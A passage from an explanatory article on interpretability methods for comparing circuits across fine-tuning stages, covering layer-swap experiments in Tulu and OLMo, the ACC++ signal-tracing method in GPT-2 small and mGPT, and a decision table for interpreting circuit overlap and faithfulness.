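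On suggested answers, M was 0.72 to 0.73 in Tulu and 0.61 to 0.62 in OLMo, and uncued answers stayed correct. The swap worked in both directions, so attention in these layers accounts for much of the change between the stages. This is good evidence that the mechanism strengthened. The absolute change was probably small, since the two stages differed by only about 0.06 in susceptibility in a related test, and 60% to 70% of that is about 0.04. The swap results came from 57 questions in Tulu and 54 in OLMo.

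The first controls failed in Tulu. The researchers had decided in advance that the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that avoided those layers and the reader layers. But random sets that included layer 17, where the main writer head is, moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did.

Gupta and colleagues then ran new controls that also excluded the writer layer. They tested 20 random sets of six layers in each pipeline, in both directions, and M stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 in all 80 results. Swapping layer 17 alone gave an M of 0.64 to 0.68, and swapping it together with the middle layers gave 0.88 to 0.89. These results support the view that the effect is limited to layers involved in the circuit. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after the first test and reused the same questions,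 so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

In an earlier run, a programming error made six of the eight random sets overlap the middle or reader layers, so the researchers excluded all eight. When they tested two other kinds of hint, one Tulu control reached 0.47, above the limit they had set. In all, they report that the results failed to meet 13 rules set in advance. Reporting these failures makes the study easier to judge, although the log of the rules has no external timestamps.

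The swap shows that the difference passes through attention in those layers, but it could originate in earlier ones. Attention patterns depend on a layer's input, so a change in layer 3 could affect where heads attend in layer 12. Swapping only the queries gave an M of 0.54 to 0.57 in OLMo, which suggests that much of the difference is in the queries. In Tulu, swapping the queries, keys or values separately gave an M between 0.33 and 0.50. These fractions needn't add up to the full effect, because each swap tests whether one part is enough by itself.

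More attention in the reader heads isn't enough to explain the change either, because swapping only the reader layers moved Tulu's behaviour away from the other checkpoint's. Measuring attention at the heads in an extracted circuit could therefore miss the layers where reinforcement learning had most of its effect.

### The same head carrying different information

High overlap can also hide a change in the computation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compared the information that reaches an attention head on different prompts. They did not change the models, so their findings apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

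Their method, ACC++, begins with a head's attention score between two tokens. If x_d is the vector at the token that is attending and x_s is the vector at the token it attends to, then:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard matrix decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's edges, and ACC++ repeats the process for the components that produced them.

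They applied ACC++ to two kinds of indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. The correct name comes first in one kind, as in the earlier Mary example, and second in the other, as in a prompt where Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives something to Kelly. The circuits formed two clear groups according to the order of the names.

Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name mover heads, was in both circuits, but the combined signals it received at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' automated method described as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the name mover relied on more general signals about repeated structure. Counting shared heads would show that the name mover was preserved but miss this difference.

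A language model wrote and graded these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical check of whether their description was informative. The evidence that the signals differ comes from comparing directions, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions. But that comparison used one representative circuit for each word order, so the exact difference may vary between prompts.

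Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components but often used signals specific to one language. The less closely related two languages were, the more their signals differed. Circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with linguistic distance measured by syntax and 0.88 with linguistic distance measured by ancestry, though with only six pairs of languages.

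A fine-tuning study could adapt this approach by counting an edge as shared only if it carries a similar signal in both models. But fine-tuning can change the directions u_k and v_k. Directions with similar strengths can also mix after a small change in the weights, so matching them by index would overstate the difference. Comparing the space spanned by the strongest few directions would be safer. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so it could miss changes earlier in the network.

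### A decision table

Suppose repeated extractions from the base model have a Jaccard similarity of 0.70, and random circuits have 0.02. The fine-tuned model's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90, and a second base circuit reaches 0.88 in the base model on new prompts. The table shows how to interpret four invented results against these levels, with the closest published case for each. Real results will often fall between these four, where the values are more informative than a label.

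| Jaccard similarity | Base circuit's faithfulness in the fine-tuned model | Most likely reading | What else could explain it | Next test | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (high) | 0.87 (passed) | Reuse or strengthening | The same heads carry different information | Patch activations across the models and compare the signals | Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version with high anchors |
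| 0.66 (high) | 0.30 (failed) | A few new edges are essential, or training added a wrapper | The base circuit was barely complete, so a small change broke it | Add the new edges in groups, and check for the base model's old answers | Qwen2.5-7B with low anchors, when the base model ran the instruct circuit |
| 0.15 (low) | 0.87 (passed) | The old connections still work, and the new ones are additional or interchangeable | The circuits differ in size, or the test kept whole components | Repeat the test with individual edges, and report retention and the new share | Entity tracking in Goat-7B, from Prakash and colleagues |
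| 0.15 (low) | 0.30 (failed) | Replacement | Training bypassed the old ability, or the base model couldn't do the task | Patch the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model to see whether the old behaviour returns | The two-rule control in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which involved no fine-tuning |
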